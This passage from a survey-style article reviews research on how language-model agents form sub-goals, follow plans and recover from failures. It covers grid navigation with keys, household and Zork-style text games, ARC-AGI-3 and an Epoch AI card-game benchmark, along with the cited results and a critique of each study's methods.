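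A plan's apparent quality was also a poor guide to whether it would work. A judging model gave the plans that DeepSeek's model wrote for ReAct an average of 2.84 out of 3, and no method averaged higher, but the agent still failed more than half the games. A written plan such as "find the key, unlock the door, enter" is therefore weak evidence that those sub-goals will guide the agent.

A written sub-goal can contradict the goal. *Multi²* (2026) includes a run in which the task was to move a plant to a yellow box, but ADaPT's planner wrote "red box". Because the paper presents a competing method, the run shows that this error can happen, but not how common it is. Sub-goals that make little sense to a human reader can still help. In TextCraft, *SCOPE* (2025) compared clear, hand-written sub-goals with much less interpretable ones from a language model, and the hand-written ones raised the success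 rate by only 2%.

Planning everything first works better when the request already contains what the agent needs to know. Otani and colleagues tested agents on questions that required looking things up, such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. An agent that wrote a full plan and revised it only after a failed step was about as accurate as one that reasoned before every step, and it used between a third and half as many tokens. They argue that full plans looked brittle in earlier work partly because the agents had no way to revise them, but say that step-by-step reasoning may still be better for exploration. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, similarly arranges planning methods by how uncertain the environment is. A full plan would be enough to reach the study if the agent could see all three rooms at the start, but the agent has to guess part of the plan if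 it sees only one room at a time.

Agents can do worse when they plan at every step than when they plan less often. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested Llama-3.3-70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent scored 0.343 when it never wrote a plan, 0.379 when it wrote one every four steps, and 0.349 when it wrote one at every step. In a search game, agents that planned at every step backtracked the most, apparently because they kept changing their plans. In TextWorld, planning helped only moderately, and the results were noisy.

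Paglieri and colleagues also trained a smaller model to play Crafter and, in some runs, penalised it for the length of its plans. In those runs it wrote fewer and shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. They suggest the model had learned to do some of the planning without writing it down. If so, an agent can have a sub-goal that never appears in its text, and researchers have to look for it in the agent's actions.

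### The key as a sub-goal in a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for sub-goals in the routes taken by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Each prompt shows the complete grid, with numbered rows and columns and one token per cell. In the experiments that involve a key, the prompt also states whether the agent is carrying it. The model reasons briefly before each move, so this is the interleaved method, although the agent could plan everything at the start.

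The researchers first tested plain navigation, without keys or doors. They made 300 grids, ten for each combination of five sizes and six densities of walls, and ran the agent ten times on each. Their main measure was the share of moves that were optimal:

$$\text{Acc}(\tau) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{1}\left(a_t \in \pi^*(s_t)\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of moves in the run $\tau$ and $\pi^*(s_t)$ is the set of best moves from the agent's position at step $t$. Accuracy was about 97% on 7 × 7 grids and 79% on 15 × 15 grids. It was 100% in open grids and 67% in mazes.

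They then changed the layouts without making them harder. They mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. All four changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest route length. Across 300 pairs of original and changed grids, the agent's performance did not differ significantly on any measure.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent responds to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. The result counts against a general preference for the original layouts. It is weaker evidence against habits such as favouring moves to the right, because the test checks for a consistent difference across the pairs. If the original goals lay in all directions, such a habit would help on some grids and hurt on others, and the effects could cancel out.

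For the experiments with keys, the researchers built three kinds of grid. In the first, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent needs the key. In the second, they removed the door but left the key, so it has no use. The third has two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and they compared it with an otherwise identical grid without a key. They report 100 runs for each of the first two kinds and 100 pairs of runs for the third, with a limit of 30 moves.

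| | Key and door | Key, no door | Two paths, key on one | Two paths, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

In the grids with a key but no door, 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

### What the agent had to work out

With the door in place, at least 98.6% of the agent's moves were optimal on each leg of the route to the key, the door and the goal. But the researchers had in effect worked out these sub-goals for the agent. The prompt explained that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, and that if a door is in the way, it should go to the key first and then to the door. The agent also didn't have to decide to take the key, since stepping onto it was enough.

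The agent only had to notice whether a door blocked the path and find the way, so the contrast between grids with and without a door is more informative than the perfect score. The agent collected the key in every run with a door and left it alone in 83% of the runs without one, although the prompt also asked it to use as few steps as possible in both. Its route depended on whether the key was useful, as it should if getting the key is only a means to an end. The useless key therefore also matters to the question of intention.

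### How much does the useless key attract the agent?

The 17% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent would have crossed the same square if it had been empty. The agent could collect the key without a detour if it lay on a shortest route, but otherwise needed at least one extra move.

The 75% should also be compared with the share expected by chance, which depends on where the key is. For example, if the agent is in an open grid and the goal is below it and to the right, moving down or right is optimal, so any mistake is a move up or left.

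| Where the key is | Mistakes that bring the agent closer to the key | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Up and to the left | up and left | 100% |
| Up and to the right | up | 50% |
| Down and to the left | left | 50% |
| Down and to the right | neither | 0% |

If all four positions were equally common, the average would be 50%, and 75% would suggest that the key attracts the agent. If most keys lay on the far side of the agent from the goal, 75% could be the rate expected by chance. Walls would also change the chance level, which Arghal and colleagues do not report for their grids. Non-optimal moves were also rare, at fewer than 3% of the total. If a typical run took about ten moves, the 75% would be based on roughly 30 moves, and a few bad runs could account for many of them.

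If the agent chose between the two paths by tossing a coin, it would take the key about 50% of the time. The reported percentages cannot come from exactly 100 pairs, but they all fit 98 pairs, with the agent taking the key in 66, or 49 pairs, with the agent taking it in 33. The probability of getting at least that many by coin toss is less than one in a thousand for 98 pairs and about one in a hundred for 49.

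However, the agent might prefer one path even without a key, for example because it tends to consider moves to the right first. The grid without a key could settle this, but the researchers do not report how often the agent took the same path there. The key made a difference of about 17 percentage points if that rate was 50%, but almost none if it was 65%.

Arghal and colleagues report that, on average, the paired runs with and without the key shared 65.6% of all the squares that either run visited. They attribute the difference to the key. But the program picks the model's tokens partly at random, so two runs on the same grid can also differ, and they don't report how much such runs overlap. They also write that the preference for the key lowered the agent's success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%. With 98 pairs, that is a difference of four runs, which could easily be chance.

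Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the agent is drawn to the key because of what the model learned in training. In games, collecting a key usually means progress, and this association may compete with the goal in the prompt. That is plausible, but the prompt alone could have the same effect. It describes keys and doors at some length even when the grid has no door, and a model that gave too much weight to "You must pick up the key" would move towards the key whatever it had learned about games. Some detours may also be navigation errors, since probing in the same study showed that the network represented the grid imprecisely.

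A few changes to the experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The researchers could remove the rules about keys from the prompt and, in a separate test, replace the key with a stone that the prompt describes at equal length. If the agent still went to the key without the rules but ignored the stone, associations from training would be the better explanation. They could also move the key to the other path. If the agent still took its old path, the key was not why it went that way.

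## What does the agent do when the plan fails?

In the grid experiments with the key, the prompt showed the agent everything, so a sound plan could not fail. Even a sound plan can fail in most text worlds. The agent may reach the kitchen and find nothing on the table, or type "unlock door" and find that the command doesn't work. To replan, it has to notice that the result differs from what it expected and find the cause. It can then repair the failed step, rebuild the rest of the plan or give up.

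### Obstacles and responses

How hard this is depends on the obstacle. Four kinds recur in the experiments, and the three-room world could contain all of them:

| Obstacle | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The game refuses a command | The agent has the key but types "unlock door" in the kitchen | Go back to the hall and try again |
| The agent has a false belief | It types "unlock door" in the hall but never picked up the key | Check what it is carrying, then fetch the key |
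| The effect appears elsewhere | It pulls a lever in the kitchen and sees no change, but the study door has opened | Walk around and look |
| The means has gone | Someone has taken the key from the kitchen | Look for another key or another way in |

"Belief" here means only that the agent acts as if something were true.

An action usually fails because one of its preconditions doesn't hold. If $s$ is the set of facts that are true at the moment, the missing ones are

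$$M = \text{pre}(a) \setminus s.$$

When the agent types "unlock door" in the kitchen with the key in hand, $M$ contains only the missing fact "in the hall". Adding "go west" repairs the plan without changing the remaining steps. If no action can make the missing fact true, the agent needs a new plan from its current state, perhaps one that uses a window. If there is no such plan, it should stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent that gives up report what it achieved, explain what stopped it, suggest what the user could do, and save its state so that the task can resume.

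The agent has only an estimate of $s$, built from what it has read so far. If it wrongly assumes that it holds the key, it computes an empty $M$ and can't explain the refusal until it checks what it is carrying.

Agents often fail to notice that anything has gone wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests how agents respond when their last action changed nothing. An agent gets two points if its reasoning mentions the failure and its behaviour adapts, one if only its behaviour adapts, and none if it carries on as though the action had worked. *STT-Arena* (2026), which changes the world partway through a task, found that agents often kept to the old plan and called the same tools with similar arguments, for example by retrying a route that had since been blocked. Some noticed the failure but misread the cause. One agent mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and so tried the wrong remedy.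 Others stopped once an intermediate action succeeded, leaving the task unfinished.

Replanning can help a good deal once the agent has seen more of the world. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents explored websites and then revised their plans once. The revised plans looked less like the ones people write. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that matched human-written plans fell from 79.6% to 65.0%. But the agents completed more sub-goals and tasks with the revised plans.

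### Errors in a household world

The household game built by Jordan and colleagues shows what these failures look like in a very simple setting. The agent had to deliver three objects to the right places within 50 turns and type "done" when it had finished. Fourteen models played 128 games each. A game counted as lost if the agent typed "done" too early, and as aborted if it ran out of turns or broke the rules on formatting. Results for five of the models were:

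| Model | Succeeded | Lost | Aborted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.4% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.1% | 41.4% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.6% | 54.7% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1% | 18.0% | 53.9% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern of errors is still useful. In more than half its games, Llama-3.3-70B announced that it had finished when at least one object was in the wrong place. The game never reported the mistake, and an agent that thinks it has succeeded has no reason to replan.

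Refused commands caused less lasting trouble, at least for the better models. Every model sometimes tried to go directly to a room that wasn't connected to the one it was in, usually just after picking up or delivering an object. In one game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typed "go to hallway" in the bedroom, and the game replied that it couldn't get there from that room. The model then went through the living room, and it moved only between connected rooms for the rest of the game. Weaker models made the same mistake many times in a single game.

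False beliefs were much more persistent. Models often treated similar objects as the same one and kept doing so despite later observations. Asked to put three things on the table, most models put them on a side table in the living room and never found the intended table. Larger models seemed less likely to enter new rooms once they had seen something similar to what they were looking for. Llama-3.3-70B found the right shelf for a book but carried the book to the kitchen and put it on a counter. It then wrote in its plan that "on the shelf" might just mean somewhere high up.

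In one game, o3-mini successfully repaired its plan. It had put a pillow on the side table, and two turns later it came across the real table in the kitchen. It then wrote a plan of nine further commands, which included going back for the pillow, and all nine were valid.

Such plans were rare. In half of the games, the prompt asked the model to list its next actions after each command. On average, only 6% to 33% of the actions o3-mini listed would have worked, depending on the version of the task. These figures understate the value of the plans, because early in a game a model might write "find apple and table", which isn't a command the game accepts but can still keep the search on track. However, o3-mini succeeded less often when it had to write plans, in 63% of games compared with 84% without them. Some of that drop may come from the extra formatting rule, since breaking it ended the game.

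### How scaffolds support replanning

The simplest way to help an agent recover is an error message that gives the cause, unlike ALFWorld's "Nothing happens". *LERa* (2025), a replanning method for robots, makes finding the cause a separate stage. When an action fails, a model looks at a camera image, explains what went wrong and how to correct it, and then writes a new plan. The method relies on the rest of the system to detect the failure. If a slice of pizza falls while the robot is putting it down and the system doesn't detect it, the robot may carry on.

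*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model criticize its own failed attempts in writing. In ALFWorld, the scaffold stopped an attempt if the agent got the same reply to the same action more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. The model then read the record and wrote a note on what it should have done differently. The scaffold saved the note, reset the game and let the agent try again with its last three notes in the prompt. Over 12 rounds of retrying, the agent solved 130 of 134 games. An agent that restarted without writing notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

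A common error in the failed runs was that the agent thought it had an object it had never picked up. It would then take many more actions without finding the source of the problem. The written criticism removed nearly all of these cases. But the reset also undid every consequence of the mistake, which doesn't happen in a real setback, so the result is more about learning between attempts than recovering within one. *PreFlect* (2026) moves the criticism earlier. A model checks a plan for likely problems before the agent acts on it. If progress stalls during the run, the model also checks each revised plan.

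A scaffold can also make the agent keep a list of hypotheses about how the world works, with the evidence for each. A *causal map* records the hypotheses that hold up as links from causes to effects, such as "pulling the lever opens the study door". This is most useful when an effect appears somewhere the agent can't see.

### The three-key dungeon

In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (2026), Derek James describes a game built around this difficulty. James wrote the ten-room dungeon from scratch so that no model could have seen a solution. The player has to find a brass, a silver and a gold key and use all three to open the final door.

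The first big puzzle is a room that rotates. It has two openings, and a player can pass between it and a neighbouring room only when an opening lines up with that room's doorway. A crank in another room turns it, and the crank's handle is in a third room. A diagram on the wall by the crank has markers for north, east, south and west, and each turns green when the passage on that side is open. The foyer is south of the rotating room, so its north exit is open when the south marker is green, but a player at the crank sees only the diagram change.

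Models up to Claude Opus 4.8 did badly at this puzzle in June 2026. Some mistook the diagram for the thing they were supposed to change, and some thought the crank opened exits in the room they were in. Those that connected the crank with the rotating room nearly always misread the green south marker and looked for a new exit south of their own position. The models also had trouble with the basic routine of turning something and then walking around to see what had changed. When they did find a change, they rarely connected it with the crank. A few got through the rotating room by luck.

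These agents had a scaffold that made them write hypotheses, predict what an action would reveal, and update the hypotheses afterwards. It also gave them a map and an inventory. Even with this support for replanning, the models drew the wrong conclusions.

*Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games* (James, 2026) describes two runs that went better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the crank, returned to the foyer and found a doorway open that had been closed. It wrote, "This contradicts my model significantly", and a turn later worked out that the crank moved the circular room. But it never added this to its causal map, even though the player has to use the crank again later. Claude Fable 5 did add the link, with the evidence that the foyer's north arch was open in one position of the crank and closed in two others, but it still didn't finish the dungeon.

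In August, Claude Opus 5 became the first model to do so. It took 76 turns, against 48 for perfect play, and it solved the rotating room by way of two wrong hypotheses:

1. It turned the crank until the east marker was green and guessed that this had rotated the foyer. It walked to the foyer, saw no change and dropped the idea.
2. It then guessed that the crank would open the gold lock, on the way to the final room, when the south marker was green. It turned the crank to that position and went to look, with a note to check the foyer's north arch again on the way. The lock had not changed. On its way back through the foyer, it saw that the passage north was open.

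The agent then corrected its causal map to show how the crank worked. It was right to drop its first guess, because the foyer doesn't rotate, but the check could easily have misled it about the foyer's exits. With the crank in that position, the way north would have been closed whatever the agent believed. The second guess was also wrong, but to test it the agent had to turn the crank to the one setting that opened the passage. This was partly luck, although the agent had also planned to look at the arch again.

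The brass key was in a container visible only in the dark, by the glow of the moss around it, so the agent had to put out its light. A bell revealed the gold key. The silver key gave the agent the most trouble, because it had to focus light on a panel with a magnifying glass. It went through three more wrong hypotheses and seven failed turns. At one point it put down the lantern, the light source it needed, and nearly left it behind but went back for it.

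The 48-turn figure is for a player who already knows every answer, so not all of the 28 extra turns were mistakes. The larger problem is that there is only one successful run, and the person who reported it also designed the game and the scaffold. The scaffold required the agent to revise its hypotheses, and its designer had changed it the night before. Nobody ran the same model without the scaffold, so it is unclear how much of the replanning came from Opus 5. Together, the model and scaffold were able to recover from several wrong theories in a game that was not in the model's training data.

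### Theories that survive success

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) looks at similar failures across many more runs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Like text adventures, they require repeated guessing and checking. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize examined 160 replays to find out why the scores were so low.

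The most common failure was to learn what an action did without working out how to use it to reach the goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth step that one control turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never planned to turn the container the right way and then dip it to copy the target pattern. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also mistook the games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off bricks, and spent its moves testing controls that did not exist.

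The models also drew false conclusions from success. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the error didn't matter. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching and pushing shapes, and the agent never recovered. Replanning starts when the agent notices a mismatch, and here none appeared until the theory was well established.

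The two models tended to err in opposite directions. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes named the right one, but then kept reconsidering. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect and then went on to compare the game with *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*. An agent that replans well has to avoid both faults, and how readily an agent reconsiders also affects whether its plans count as intentions. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test and ARC Prize used a separate set-up that asked it to describe its thinking. Coding agents did the first pass of the analysis, and a person checked the findings.

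Newer models have largely solved these games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and GPT-6.2 100%.

Part of the improvement depends on what the scaffold keeps. An agent that loses its reasoning may still know that it abandoned a theory but not why. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the scaffold discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old context instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% when its hidden reasoning also carried over.

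With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it wasn't solving them by trying everything. In another scaffold that let it run code, it wrote a program for one maze game that compared its predictions with what it observed. Some scaffolds now require such a check. Retrodict, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, makes the agent show that a proposed rule fits everything recorded so far before it may use another move on that rule.

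### Why agents repeat what has just failed

The most basic replanning failure is repeating the same action. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted runs in which an agent made the same call at least three times in a row. This happened in 12.4% of one model's runs, often shortly before it gave up, and in 28.9% of another's. In 55.3% of its runs, the second model also restated a plan that had already failed.

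Stronger models get out of loops more often. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), an agent has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those cases. On medium tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of cases and Llama in 17%. On the hardest tasks, several models returned to the same page six or seven times.

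It is natural to suppose that the model hasn't understood the error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models and found a different cause. Let $C$ be the context before a failed action $a$, and $C'$ the same context with the action and its error message added. The *corrective gain* is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C').$$

$G$ is positive if the error message makes the failed call less likely, as intended. $G$ was negative for all six models. On average, each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely after the failure. Compared with the correct call and two other wrong ones, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

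To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that did not reveal whether the call had worked. The effect was still 83% as large. The models were mostly copying text that was now in their context, much as the trading agents in the goal-drift experiments copied their own past behaviour. The content of the error message made little difference, even when it included the correct argument. In the three-room world, a small model that had typed "unlock door" and read "You don't have the key" would be more likely to type "unlock door" again.

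Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 office tasks with different scaffolds:

| What the scaffold does after a failure | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
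| Blocks the model from writing the failed call again | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Replaces the call and blocks it | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deletes the failed step | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deleting the failed step did the most harm. It returned the model to the context in which it had made the mistake, and since the program always picked the most probable token, the model made the same mistake again. Some randomness in the choice of tokens would weaken this effect. Blocking the failed call clearly reduced repetition but did not help the agent solve more tasks. An agent that can't type "unlock door", for example, still has to think of looking for the key. Instructing the agent not to repeat calls raised the number of tasks solved from 10 to 14, but any effect on repetition may have been due to chance.

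All of Gumaan's models had fewer than two billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in the larger ones. The results therefore explain loops in small models, but the same explanation is only a possibility for large models.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) describes a related effect in GPT-4o, a much larger model. The agent had to open a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts and find out by trying them which ones blocked others. In a simulation, the researchers sometimes told it the opposite of what an action had done. GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23% of trials when the reports were accurate and in about 66% when 40% of the reports were reversed. The false reports probably helped by breaking up the agent's loops, since they can't have taught it how the puzzle worked. Loops were less common at that level of noise and were associated with lower success overall.

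Most scaffolds use blunter methods against loops, such as a limit on the number of steps or a check for repeated actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a check that reports a loop if the same action appears twice within a window of $W$ steps. This rule can interrupt a sensible plan. In the run through the three-room world, the agent typed "go north" at step 1, when the door was locked, and again at step 6, when it was open. With a window of five steps or more, the scaffold would report a loop as the agent walked into the study. The rule that Shinn and colleagues used would not report a loop here, because it also compares the game's replies.

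## How far do agents get in long text games?

The best plan for the three-room world has five actions. The Infocom games in *TextQuests* take hundreds of actions, and an object the player finds early may not matter until much later. To finish a game, an agent has to keep its goal, find sub-goals and recover from failed plans over a very long run. Its score also depends on things like how well it remembers the map and whether it has already read the solution.

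### *TextQuests*

The agent plays each of the 25 games for up to 500 steps, with an instruction to finish the game. The scaffold keeps the whole history in the context, which can grow past 100,000 tokens. The agent can also return to any earlier step, much as human players do by saving the game, so a fatal mistake doesn't have to end the run. Phan and colleagues ran every model once without help and once with the official hint booklets in the prompt. They measured progress by checkpoints, not by the games' own points. These were some of the results in August 2025:

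| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 |

No model finished a game without hints.

The booklets give away much of the plan. At the dam in *Zork I*, for example, the player must activate the control panel and then turn a bolt with a wrench, and the booklet lists these steps. A hint can also prevent a useless sub-goal. In *Wishbringer*, another of the games, the player comes to a locked gate. The only key belongs to the gravedigger, who is nowhere to be seen, and the way out is through a different gate. An agent that worked backwards from the locked gate would conclude that it needed the key and search for it in vain.

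Finding a plan and carrying it out seem to be partly separate abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 made almost the same progress without hints, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was 23 points ahead with hints. Even GPT-5 fell well short of the end with hints. A lack of steps explains little of this shortfall, since another 300 raised its progress only from 70.0% to 74.7%.

Agents often had false memories. They recalled picking up objects they had never taken, and in *Zork I* they misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. They also had trouble retracing their steps. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and could not get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had typed on the way up. As the history grew longer, agents became more likely to repeat old actions than to form new plans. The scaffold had not deleted any of the history, so these failures came from how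 the models used it.

These scores are more than a year old. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create *TextQuests*, has since added text adventures to a dashboard of its own tests of new models. Gemini 3 Pro led the dashboard's text index in late 2025, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. That index averages five tests, including coding and expert reasoning, so the lead is only indirect evidence about the games.

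### Three tests on *Zork*

Three projects that reported results in 2026 used *Zork I*, in which the player collects treasures underground and puts them in a trophy case in a white house. The projects gave the models very different amounts of help.

Of these studies, Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, gave the model the least guidance. The shorter prompt contained only the name of the game, *Zork*, and a request for commands. The longer one added advice from the game's manual and an explanation of the aim. A run ended when the player died, when the model gave up, or after 500 moves.

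In *zork-bench*, Aiken (2026) let models take notes and varied whether they had a map. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* supplied the manual, a map and a guide to beating the game.

| | Gerrits | Aiken | Affine Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Several, including Kimi K2.5, GLM and Claude Sonnet | Several, including o3-pro and GPT-5.4-pro |
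| Help | None, or advice from the manual | Notes, with no map, a self-drawn map or a full map | Manual, map and full guide |
| Length | Up to 500 moves | 500 turns | Up to 400 actions for the better models |
| Result | Best model reached about 75 of 350 points | Most models found a couple of treasures and under half the rooms | o3-pro scored 222; GPT-5.4-pro nearly finished |

The guide probably accounts for much of the difference. A person with the same materials as Affine Layer's models scored the full 350 points in 360 actions, so the task was mainly to follow a known plan. The models still failed at this. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely but had picked up a leaflet at the start, and the extra load kept it from climbing a chimney on the route. GPT-5.4-pro, which Affine Layer added in April 2026, came close to the end but couldn't complete the game because it had died earlier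 and lost points. Affine Layer ran each model only once, so small differences between the models mean little.

In one of Gerrits's runs, a sub-goal displaced the goal it was meant to serve. Claude Opus 4.5 was carrying treasures to the trophy case and had to climb the same kind of narrow chimney, so it dropped the treasures to be light enough. It reached the case with nothing to put in it, opened a trap door and went back down for the treasures. The trap door crashed shut behind it, as it had before. In another run, Claude dropped its lantern to mark a path and later walked into the dark without a light.

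### Do newer models have the same limits?

Neither the longer prompt nor extended thinking improved the scores in Gerrits's test. The models also repeated failed actions, and ChatGPT returned several times to a mailbox it had already emptied. Gerrits concludes that the models lack metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and that larger models or more training data would probably not solve the problem.

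Gerrits's test only weakly supports such a general claim. It had five runs for each combination of model and prompt, and no human players. When Aiken gave people new to *Zork* an hour with the game, they got no further than most of the models, so low scores may partly reflect the game's difficulty. Gerrits also ended a run at the player's first death, whereas an agent in *TextQuests* could go back and try again.

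Repetition can come from an agent's scaffold rather than a failure of metacognition. In Affine Layer's test, o3-pro kept retrying the same command while the scaffold was filtering its commands. The loops mostly stopped once Affine Layer removed the filter.

Later models have done much better at these games. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the unpublished three-key dungeon in August. According to Kenny's *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), GPT-6 Astra later won *NetHack*, a notoriously difficult game that draws its dungeon in text characters. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so a memorised list of commands would be useless. Kenny had spent months building scaffolds for other models and watching them struggle. Astra wrote its own scaffold, with memory files and small programs for the tedious parts, and won on its third attempt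 after 37,140 game turns. It could consult the game's source code, so it didn't have to discover the rules by playing.

Astra also did well in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where the rules were unknown. ARC Prize describes how it turned its observations into logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the game's state. Models have also improved quickly at the card game Slay the Spire. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that models that could barely win a few months earlier now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

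Gerrits's prediction about larger models therefore looks wrong. Newer language models can notice that a strategy has failed and try another, at least with a suitable scaffold. But none of these results repeats Gerrits's test, which allowed one life, no notes and no guide, so they don't show how far a current model would get in *Zork* that way.

### Learning a card game by playing it

An agent that plays well on its first try may have learned nothing during the test, so Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests for learning by having agents play the same unfamiliar card game repeatedly. The player explores a wilderness, deals with animals and obstacles, and can achieve up to 21 objectives in the part of the game Epoch AI uses. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play it once.

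The agent receives the rules as text and acts through tools, but it has to discover the objectives itself. In the standard test it plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two playthroughs, so it can use the first eight to explore. The scaffold compacts the history as the agent plays, so the agent has to write notes to keep specific details.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, published on 1 July 2026, shows flat learning curves for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 over 30 games each. None of them came close to an expert player's 20 objectives.

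Poor tactics were a major cause. When an enemy or obstacle tires the player, cards move from the player's deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert first removes these threats cheaply and then pursues the objectives. The agents often went straight for an objective and ran out of cards. In other words, they neglected an instrumental goal:

| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
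|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The agents also explored too little. Players build their own decks, and the best deck may allow twice as many objectives as the worst. There are 32 basic types of deck, but depending on the model, agents used the same one in 50% to 100% of practice playthroughs. Claude Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Opus 4.1. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more.

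Some of the low scores may have come from the test setup. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the scaffold compacted its history earlier, a gain of nearly three objectives and about as much as the first strategy guide had added. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same setting. In August, Epoch AI also rewrote the prompt to make it clearer that agents had to discover the objectives themselves. An agent that had misunderstood this could have purposefully pursued the wrong goals.

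### A card that was too good

Epoch AI recruited 15 people for a comparison in July and August, and two dropped out. The participants played through a text interface with the same information as the agents. The best human score so far is a perfect 21.

Scores rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra's release in September. Frontier models now scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best players. But Astra's improvement involved a card that let it avoid much of the difficulty of managing fatigue and travel. The best human player had found the same trick, while earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it.

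Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September and published Astra's score from runs without it. It also reran several other strong models, and their scores did not change significantly. The ban makes sense if the aim is to test a broad range of skills. The original result is still interesting as evidence about goals, because Astra had found a way that other models had overlooked to achieve the objectives efficiently. Similarly, if the study in the three-room world had an open window, climbing through it would be a good plan, but an experimenter testing whether the agent could find the key would have to shut the window.

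### Did the agents learn?

A higher score doesn't show that an agent learned more, since a newer model may simply start out better. Epoch AI therefore also runs each model without practice. The agent plays only twice and knows that both games count. The *learning score* is

$$L = S_{10} - S_{2},$$

where $S_{10}$ is the better of the last two playthroughs in a run of ten, and $S_2$ is the better of the two in the short run. Suppose one agent achieves 12 objectives with or without practice, while another goes from 5 to 10. The first is the better player, with a learning score of 0, but only the second has learned, with a score of 5.

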